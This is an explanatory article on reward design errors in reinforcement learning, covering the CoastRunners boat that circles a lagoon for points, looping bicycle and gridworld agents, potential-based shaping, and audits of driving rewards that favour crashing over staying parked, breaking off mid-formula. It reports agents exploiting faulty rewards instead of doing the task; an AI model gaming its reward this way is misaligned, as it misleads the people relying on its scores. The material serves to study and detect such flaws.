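# Reward design errors in reinforcement learning, and benchmarks that can detect them

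## Rewards, task metrics and benchmark scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the correct ones. A designer writes a rule that gives the program a number after each decision, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to maximise the total. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, run the cooling of data centres and train language models. The algorithm works only from these numbers, so if the rule contains an error, the program can earn a high total and still fail at the job. Researchers also use such totals to compare learning algorithms, so the same error can produce a wrong ranking.

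### Basic terms

The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by changing it. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess.

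Many examples in this field use a gridworld, a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are moves in the four directions.

A learning algorithm does not simply look for the largest next reward. It looks for a policy with a large return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

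G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, n is the number of steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. For example, an agent might be three moves from its goal. The first two moves earn −1 each, the third reaches the goal and earns 10, and γ is 0.9. The return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. Without discounting it would be 8. Chance often affects what happens in an episode, so the aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

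Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could go on forever, and favours getting to a reward sooner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the agent's only incentive to save two steps is that difference of 0.02. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The discount factor is therefore part of the task description, and Murphy treats it, like the reward function, as something the designer has to choose.

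The reward function, discount factor and starting states determine the expected return of every possible policy, which ranks the policies from best to worst before any learning takes place. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Brad Knox uses this ranking to define a perfectly aligned reward function as one that ranks outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, as the people with a stake in the task would. For a gridworld where the aim is to reach the goal quickly, a reward of −1 per step until arrival meets this definition. With no discounting, the return is minus the travel time, so the policy with the highest expected return has the shortest average trip.

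### A boat race scored in points

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing video game. Most players think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the AI company OpenAI trained on the game CoastRunners. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games because it assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there instead of racing, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the course, but its score was on average 20 percent higher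 than that of human players.

It helps to distinguish the reward, the task metric and the benchmark score. The reward is what the agent learned from, which in this case was the points. The task metric measures what the designer wants achieved, which here would be whether the boat finished, and how fast. The benchmark score is the number a benchmark reports for comparing algorithms, and OpenAI had intended to use the points for that too. Because the points served as both reward and benchmark score, the results could not show a failure on the task metric, and someone had to watch the boat to detect it.

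The comparison with human players involves the same confusion. OpenAI reported it only in points, but the people were presumably trying to win a race. The agent's 20 percent higher score reflects a real advantage in collecting targets but does not measure racing ability.

Vocabulary is part of the problem. Knox lists other terms for the return: "utility" in utility theory, "fitness" in work on evolutionary algorithms, and "performance metric" or "score" in everyday language. In ordinary speech a score measures success, but a return does so only if the reward function is right.

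The points in CoastRunners were a proxy reward, used in place of the task metric because the game already computed them. According to OpenAI, the points came with the game and were not added to speed up learning. The researchers assumed they measured how well the agent raced. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead describes the points as shaping, meaning extra reward for behaviour thought to lead to success. The layout of the targets along the route is consistent with that description.

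### What a benchmark compares

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare how well different algorithms learn. They usually have no use for the trained policies themselves, such as one that steers the boat in CoastRunners.

The exploit in the lagoon arguably did no harm if the game is only a benchmark. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind write that when Atari games serve as a benchmark, the purpose is to find out whether algorithms can solve difficult tasks, and it does not matter whether an agent does so through a loophole. An unexpected exploit is even a good sign from that point of view, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. The exploit becomes a problem when somebody wants the intended outcome in the real world.

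This is right if the only question is which algorithm is better at maximising a given number, but people usually draw broader conclusions from benchmark results. Suppose that on CoastRunners, algorithm A produces a boat that circles the lagoon and scores 120, while algorithm B produces a boat that finishes every race and scores 100. An engineer who picks A for a racing game without a lagoon because it scored higher is relying on evidence that has nothing to do with racing. OpenAI's benchmark was supposed to measure performance on racing games, so it encouraged this inference.

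Exploiting a loophole can also be easier than doing the intended task. Completing the course requires steering through changing surroundings for a distant reward, while circling a lagoon means repeating a short manoeuvre that earns a reward every few seconds. If a researcher picked the game to test long-range planning, a high score may no longer be evidence of it. The argument that loopholes are harmless in benchmarks works best when finding and using the loophole is at least as hard as doing the task, which is sometimes the case. Points alone cannot show whether it is, but recording the number of finished races alongside them would help considerably.

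### Sparse and dense rewards

The obvious remedy is to use the task metric as the reward (1 for finishing the race, 0 for everything else), but such a reward is usually sparse. It is zero for almost every state and action, so, as Murphy notes, the agent at first gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it achieves the goal by chance.

If success takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, an untrained agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million episodes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Until the first success, every episode has a return of zero, so the learning algorithm treats an attempt that went wrong at the last choice the same as one that went wrong at the first.

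Designers therefore replace the sparse reward with a dense one, which is informative at most steps. For tasks defined by a goal, Murphy describes a sparse reward that is 1 if the current state is the goal state and 0 otherwise, and a dense reward that measures how similar the current state is to the goal. For example, if the state is a camera image and the goal is a sentence, a neural network can turn each into a list of numbers, and the reward is the similarity of the two lists.

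Sparsity is one reason to use a substitute for the task metric. Another is that the metric often cannot be computed from the information available at a single step. Murphy gives the example of an agent instructed to shear a sheep for its wool in the video game Minecraft. One frame, or even two in succession, may not show whether the agent has done it. For MineDojo, a simulator built on the game, researchers trained a separate model on a large collection of videos with text, and used it to rate how well the last several frames matched the instruction. That rating is a proxy reward, and it includes any mistakes the model makes. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the boat race, that capturing exactly what one wants is often difficult or infeasible, so people use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. The company added that this often works well.

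A change to the reward that causes this failure can look harmless. Knox returns to the gridworld and replaces −1 per step with a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. This seems to describe the same task, but the return is now the number of moves made towards the goal. From three cells away, the direct route earns 3 and ends the episode. An agent that steps back and then forward again earns another 1 for every two moves, and without discounting or a time limit it can repeat this forever. As with the boat in the lagoon, the agent with the highest return never reaches the goal.

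In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) credit an earlier researcher, Jonathan Sorg, with distinguishing between rewards that define the task and rewards that leave "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it efficiently. A designer could write these as two functions, but according to Knox, most reinforcement-learning problems in practice have a single reward function that already contains the bread crumbs. If a benchmark reports the return from such a function, its score includes the bread-crumb rewards as well as the rewards for the task itself.

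### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

So far the errors look avoidable in principle, because a more careful designer would have written a better rule. The idea that a suitable rule always exists is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward.

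Abel and colleagues studied which tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward, the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each type, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

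One of their examples is based on the logical function "exclusive or", and a simplified version can be checked using only addition. An agent passes through two rooms and presses a left or a right button in each. The buttons don't affect where it goes next. The task is to press different buttons in the two rooms, in either order. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first room, and c and d the rewards, already discounted, for left and right in the second. The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c. The two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. For both acceptable policies to earn more than both unacceptable ones, (a + d) + (b + c) must be larger than (a + c) + (b + d). Both sums add the same four numbers, so they are always equal and no choice of rewards can work.

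The reward fails because the right action in the second room depends on what happened in the first, and the state doesn't record that. If the state includes the earlier button press, a reward of 1 for pressing the other button expresses the task perfectly. Designers can often add this kind of history to the state, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

Abel and colleagues also found such cases when they drew random sets of acceptable policies for tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people care about, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often a designer will meet this limit. They also supplied an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward exists and constructs it if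 so.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. If a person's preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, some reward function always fits them, but it may depend on the entire history. A reward on single steps requires a fifth condition. Adding the same experience before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that acts as the discount, but must not reverse it. The two-room task breaks this condition because the better button in the second room depends on which button was pressed in the first. Another option is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies.

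The boat race, however, was easy to express as a reward. A reward of 1 for crossing the finish line, with a discount factor between 0 and 1, ranks a fast finish above a slow one and any finish above circling in a lagoon. The hard part would have been getting an agent to learn from such a sparse reward.

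## Shaping rewards that change the best behaviour

The usual remedy for a sparse reward is shaping, which rewards the agent for progress as well as for success. Knox found shaping in 13 of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. But the bonus for progress becomes part of the return, so the behaviour with the highest return may no longer be the one that completes the task.

### Bonuses for progress

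An early case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which an agent had to balance on a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal rather than for reaching it. It learned to ride in circles, collecting reward indefinitely without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they solved the problem, so the circling presumably came from an earlier version of the reward.

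This is the same kind of loop as the stepping back and forth in Knox's gridworld. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) writes that early users of shaping soon found that agents could gain reward by revisiting a rewarding area many times when leaving it carried no penalty.

Researchers still write bicycle rewards by hand. The controller in *CycleRL* (2026) learns from a sum of terms for staying upright and holding a target speed and heading, with penalties for jerky control. A bicycle that rode in circles would be off its heading for most of each lap, so this reward doesn't encourage circling. The paper lists reward shaping among the important engineering decisions that remain.

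Adding a goal reward and discounting to the gridworld shows how large the incentive to loop can be. The agent again starts three steps away, the goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.99. Each step closer earns 1, and a step away earns nothing. If it walks straight to the goal, it earns 1, then 1, then 1 + 10, so its return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 × 11 ≈ 12.8. If it steps forward and back for ever, it earns 1 on every second step:

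1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.3

Pacing up and down is worth about four times as much as arriving.

A designer could try to fix this by making the goal worth more. At γ = 0.99, the goal would have to be worth about 49 before an agent standing next to it did better by entering than by pacing. At γ = 0.999, it would have to be worth about 499. At γ = 0.9, the original bonus does no harm, because pacing returns 5.3 and the direct route returns 10.8. Testing the reward only at 0.9 would therefore not reveal the problem at 0.99.

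### Rewards for the stages of a task

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another, in episodes of 150 steps (7.5 seconds). They began with a sparse reward: 1 for each step on which the bricks were stacked, and 0 otherwise. The arm never learned the full task this way, because random movement is very unlikely to produce a grasp and then a stack.

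Popov and colleagues then added rewards for the stages, giving 0.125 for having the fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for a finished stack. The agents learned to pick up the brick but not to stack it. They learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second. This took fewer than 10 million steps, which Popov and colleagues estimated would take under 10 hours on 16 robots.

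While designing these rewards, they found that an agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, a failure that later became well known. They had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which also rises when the brick is turned upside down.

The two accounts differ on what the reward was for. Krakovna and colleagues treat the height as a poor description of the finished stack, and suggest also requiring the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues describe an error in the reward for grasping, which is an intermediate stage. On their account, this was a shaping error, and a better description of the finished stack would not have fixed it.

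Popov and colleagues also mention an agent that would not stack the brick, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. With the values they published, holding the brick for 100 steps earns 25, while letting go and having the bricks stacked for 90 of those steps earns 90. Stacking still earned the highest return, so an agent that kept holding the brick had failed to find the best behaviour.

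This depends on the episode continuing after success. If the episode had ended as soon as the bricks were stacked, the agent would have received the reward of 1 for stacking only once, and holding the brick until time ran out would have been the best behaviour by far.

Marklund and colleagues studied this kind of problem mathematically in an example with three states. They measured a policy by its average reward per step. The agent starts in a waiting state worth 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of succeeding, which takes the agent to an intermediate state worth −1. There the agent can stay or move to a goal worth M, after which it returns to the waiting state.

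Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, because it is on the way to the goal. A full round now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward stays there forever. Under the original reward, it gets −1 per step, the worst result any policy can have.

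Marklund and colleagues prove, for the three-state example only, that mixing even a small share of a state's value into its reward has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough. A state's value is the reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. They expect the same problem wherever the agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in, or return to, states that lead to them. The pacing agent fits this description because arriving ends the episode, whereas it can keep approaching for ever.

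Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which it has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The reward function, learned from human feedback, gave reward for being at the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way to reward progress without changing the best policy. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, state their theorem in full. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

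F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore receives a reward for the change in potential. It gains a bonus when it moves to a better state and loses roughly the same amount when it moves back.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, consider an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The shaping rewards add the following to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

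The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every other potential between the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and what remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer can make that term zero by setting the final state's potential to zero. Either way, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return. This amount depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change their order.

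In the example with the goal three steps away, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and stepping back again gives −0.97. Over the direct route, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1.02 + 0.99 × 1.01 + 0.9801 × 1 = 3. They also add up to 3 for the agent that paces for ever, so only the goal reward makes the two behaviours' returns differ.

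| Reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 9.8 | 0 |
| Goal reward plus 1 for each step closer | 12.8 | 50.3 |
| Goal reward plus potential-based shaping | 12.8 | 3.0 |

According to course slides from Brown University (2024), the intuition for the case without discounting is that the shaping rewards around any closed loop should add up to zero. The slides also state that a generalised form of this condition is both sufficient and necessary for leaving the best policy unchanged. It must be necessary only for a guarantee that covers every task, because the plain bonus of 1 per step did no harm in the example at γ = 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

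The theorem also helps to explain the three-state example. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the value of a state as its potential, and the faulty reward that Marklund and colleagues analyse contains that value. Their agent receives the value on every step it spends in the state, whereas potential-based shaping rewards only changes in the potential. An agent that stayed in the intermediate state would gain nothing from potential-based shaping on average.

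### Conditions and limits of the theorem

The potential must be bounded, and in the basic theorem it depends only on the state. The γ in the formula must equal the discount factor in the agent's return, or the terms will not cancel.

The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent in a state with zero potential can move to either of two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 109.9 for entering the first state and 990 for entering the second. For any γ above about 0.1, the shaped reward is higher for the second state, even though its original reward is lower.

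Grześ's rule applies to any state in which an episode stops, including when it stops because of a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

This rule can make a safe bonus penalise the agent for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer measures progress in the three-step example by the distance covered, so the potential is 0 at the start, then 1, then 2. The goal must have a potential of zero, so the last step has a shaping reward of −2, which cancels the earlier bonuses. The best policy is still to walk straight to the goal, but such a bonus may not help a learner much.

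Adamczyk and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show which potential to choose or guarantee faster learning. They tested a method that uses a multiple of the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so none has to be written by hand. On 40 Atari games, it improved the score by more than 10 percent in 21 and made it worse in 6.

These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they reported only the best of six multiples for each game. The experiments also went well beyond their convergence proof, which holds only for multiples below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). That limit is about 0.005 at the discount factor they used, and the smallest multiple they tried on Atari was 0.5.

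A learner that doesn't reach the best policy may also learn a different policy with shaping than without it. The theorem compares exact expected returns, but a neural network has to estimate them from limited experience. Knox says that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner is tabular, meaning that it stores a separate estimate for each state. The Lego agents that grasped the brick and got no further show that a learner can fail to learn the right behaviour even when the reward favours it.

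### A different reward for a limited learner

Knox's advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", which generally means not shaping rewards at all. He cites two standard textbooks in support, by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about how to do the task should build that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

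Potential-based shaping is close to this advice. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora proved that for a tabular learner with a fixed potential, the shaping is equivalent to starting with different value estimates.

Popov and colleagues instead used such knowledge to choose the starting positions. They began each episode at a random point along the path that an already trained controller took through the task. With these starts, agents given only the plain reward for a finished stack learned the task within 1 million steps. The plain reward still failed when episodes started only with both bricks on the table or with one already in the gripper. The method requires a person or program that can already do at least part of the task.

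Designers may also have reason to deliberately use a reward that differs from their objective. This argument goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), whom Marklund and colleagues cite for the finding that rewards for intermediate goals can speed up learning. The designer still measures success by the task metric, but chooses whichever reward leads a particular agent to do best on it. An agent with unlimited time, memory and foresight would lose nothing by using the task metric as its reward, but a more limited agent might do better with a different reward.

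An extreme example is an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next reward. Three steps from the goal, the goal reward gives it no reason to prefer any direction. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because at γ = 0 the formula reduces to −Φ(s), which is the same for every action. But the plain bonus of 1 for each step closer leads this agent straight to the goal. Although this bonus causes endless pacing at γ = 0.99, it is the better reward here because it changes which policy has the highest return.

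Marklund and colleagues mention a parallel in evolutionary biology. Animals seem to have inborn desires for food and play, although these relate only indirectly to genetic fitness. On this account, such desires survive because they speed up learning.

The argument is sound, but a reward chosen this way suits one particular agent. If someone later gives the short-sighted agent more foresight, the bonus that guided it to the goal can make it pace back and forth. The designer also needs the task metric to choose the reward, so the argument does not justify judging the agent by its shaped return.

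The advice to reward outcomes is about how to define the task, while Singh, Lewis and Barto were concerned with how to train an agent to do it, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Knox's own list of safe methods includes gradually reducing the shaping reward during training, and using a shaped reward inside a larger algorithm that evaluates the results with an unshaped one.

He recommends first writing a reward function that expresses the task without shaping, then adding the shaping reward as a separate function if necessary. The designer can then plot the return with and without shaping during training. In the pacing example, the shaped return would climb towards 50 while the unshaped return stayed at zero.

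## Missing outcomes and wrong weights, and how to check for them

A reward without shaping can still be wrong. The designer may leave out an outcome that matters, or include every outcome but give some the wrong weight. Both mistakes are easy to make in rewards for driving, where people care about many things at once.

### Outcomes left out of the reward

If the reward omits an outcome, the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in an outcome the reward includes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that earns reward for progress towards its destination but none for the passengers' experience. The car may learn to accelerate and brake violently, because a rough ride doesn't reduce its reward. The paper lists other outcomes a driving reward might need to cover, including travel time, collisions, traffic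 law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it.

The obvious fix is to add the missing term, but some outcomes are hard to measure. A survey after every ride would annoy passengers, and self-reports are biased. Repeat bookings might be better evidence. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and there is no obvious way to convert these into one number. Another proposal is to penalise the agent for any large effect on its surroundings, which would cover outcomes nobody thought to list. Knox and colleagues warn that this penalty may have the same problems as shaping.

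A term can also measure the right outcome badly. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A car that always stops halfway then earns the same average reward, 0.5 per trip, as a car that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others. Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

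Designers also sometimes count an outcome twice. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both include damage to the car.

### Outcomes traded at the wrong rate

Most driving rewards are weighted sums, so the weights determine how much of one outcome offsets a given amount of another. The designers of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, published a reward that adds 1 for each metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, it subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

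Another reward for the same simulator gives a car 4.9 for every tenth of a second it drives at 5 metres per second and subtracts 10 for a collision, so about two tenths of a second of driving offsets the penalty. Under both rewards, a collision also ends the episode, so the car mainly loses the reward for the rest of the trip.

A reward function can reasonably trade one outcome against another. A penalty for fuel use could in principle discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but with correct weights it would be negligible compared with the penalty for a collision. Shaping terms, by contrast, represent things nobody wants for their own sake, so nobody benefits if the agent gives up some safety to stay closer to the centre of its lane.

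Designers often have no principled way to choose the weights, because the outcomes are measured in different units. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead. Governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Designers still have to judge how much each outcome is worth, but people outside the project can see those values and dispute them.

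### A survey of driving rewards

The 19 driving papers mentioned earlier come from the same work. Knox and colleagues reviewed every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected driving venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 of the 19 for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode, so they had to write to the researchers for the other nine.

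They were confident that 13 papers used shaping and that 4 did not, and considered the other 2 arguable. The shaping terms encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes, keep away from other vehicles or steer straight. Such advice can be bad. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

Eight of the 13 were studied closely, and none of them described its shaping reward separately from the rest of the reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy. Only one discussed a harmful effect, which was that its racing cars kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line. Most of the eight evaluated their trained agents with measures other than the return. If one of these agents crashes often, a reader can't easily tell whether it learned badly or learned what the reward encouraged.

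Knox and colleagues then applied a simple test. They calculated the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car. They could run the test on nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to the car that crashed.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
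|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA's own reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
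| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The returns are comparable only within a row. Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for driving through a crowd, but this appears to be a misprint because the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the rest of their calculation.

The seven reward functions fail for much the same reason. They reward the car continuously for moving, so half a trip receives about half the reward of a completed trip, and the penalty for the crash is too small to cancel it. In six of the seven, the trip that ends in a crash receives between 47 and 50 percent of the completed trip's reward.

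Knox and colleagues point out that the racing game shouldn't count against its designers, because a crash in a game harms nobody. Excluding it leaves six failures among eight rewards for ordinary driving. The exact returns depend on assumptions about speed and distance, such as a trip of 1 km when a paper didn't give a length. These assumptions would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse most of the results.

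The calculation leaves out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Including it would not improve the results for the seven reward functions, because the reward for driving arrives before the penalty for crashing, so discounting shrinks the penalty more.

### Indifference points

The two rewards that pass this test could still encourage dangerous driving. A car may earn more by staying parked than by making a trip that is sure to end in a crash, but less than by making a trip with a high risk of crashing. To find out how much risk a reward allows, Knox and colleagues calculate its indifference point, the probability of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

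Let G be the return of each outcome and p the probability that a trip succeeds. If every other trip ends in a crash halfway, the indifference point is the p that satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

A probability of success is hard to compare with accident statistics, so the next step is to turn it into a distance per collision. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers the full length L, and each crash adds half of L:

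distance per collision = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × L

Suppose the reward for a 10 km trip is 100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash at the halfway point. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability of success is p = 50/150 = 1/3, or one successful trip for every two crashes. The car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km on each of the other two, so it crashes twice in 20 km, or once per 10 km. An agent that does slightly better than this gets more reward on average by driving than by staying parked, so the reward favors driving even with a collision about every 10 km, though a penalty of 50 may have looked substantial.

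The same calculation for the intersection-crossing reward gives a p of 0.83 and a collision every 0.11 km. The reward for driving through a crowd is the safest of the nine, with a p of 0.96 and a collision every 1.02 km. The other seven have no indifference point, because even a guaranteed crash gets more reward than staying parked.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk teenagers drive between police-reported collisions. They started with American drivers aged 16 and 17, who have the most collisions per kilometre of any age group, and assumed that being over the legal alcohol limit makes a crash 37 times as likely. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would give driving a higher return than not driving for a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

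The human figures are rough, but the gap is large enough to tolerate large errors. How to score a parked car is a bigger uncertainty. For the intersection, Knox and colleagues gave it a small penalty for every step until time ran out, for a total of −1. For the motorway, they assumed that the car could refuse to set out and earn 0. If it could also earn 0 that way at the intersection, the indifference point would rise to a collision every 0.26 km, which is still extremely dangerous. In the crowd, however, even a successful trip earns −31.4, so a car that could earn 0 by staying parked would never drive. The calculation therefore also shows whether the designer has thought about what reward a car should get for refusing to drive.

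### The risk of an agent that never drives

One objection is that realistic penalties would stop an agent from learning. Suppose the designer of the 10 km trip wants the indifference point to be one collision per 100,000 km. The formula then requires a return of −999,950 for a crash. An untrained agent crashes on most trips, so it would quickly learn that staying parked earns more. Staying parked is the right choice while it drives that badly, but the agent would then stop collecting the experience it needs to improve.

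Even the original penalty could have this effect. An agent that completes one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 from driving, which is worse than 0 for staying parked. If a crash returned only −1, its expected return from driving would be 9.1, and it would keep driving.

Knox and colleagues accept that an agent can get stuck in this way, but they don't think the reward should be permanently lenient. A collision penalty low enough to keep a beginner driving is far too low for a competent driver, so the right amount of leniency changes as the agent improves. The definition of the task should not change with the agent's skill. They suggest either starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well or treating the leniency as explicit, temporary shaping, with a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its true value during training.

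This reply is convincing about how to define the task, but nobody in the survey had tried it. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from a suitably strict reward.

### Eight checks for a reward function

Knox and colleagues recommend eight checks, including comparing a crash with a parked car and calculating an indifference point. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning that the designer should investigate.

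| Check | What to look for | Failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how the agent behaves, without a guarantee or a good argument that they are harmless | Flaw |
| Preference order | A pair of outcomes that the reward ranks differently from people | Flaw |
| Indifference points | A tolerance for risk that people would not accept | Flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that the reward encourages | Flaw |
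| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term in the reward | Warning |
| Redundant outcomes | Two or more terms that measure the same thing | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until a particular agent performed well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, step length or conditions for ending an episode | Warning |

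The loophole check requires a trained agent. When the agent does something undesirable, the designer calculates the return of that episode, then changes the episode as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and calculates the return again. If the return falls, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. For the boat in CoastRunners, the designer would compare the points from a lap of the lagoon with the points from spending the same time on the course.

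Most of the other checks need only the reward function and some arithmetic, so a designer can do them before training. But passing them proves little, because although seven of the driving rewards failed an obvious comparison, a better reward might fail only on one that nobody makes. A single failure also doesn't show how serious the problem is, unless people strongly prefer one of the two outcomes.

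### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

The preference check has only two results, pass or fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a number they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. A person ranks several trajectories, or gambles between them, and a program ranks the same items by their expected return. The coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

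σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

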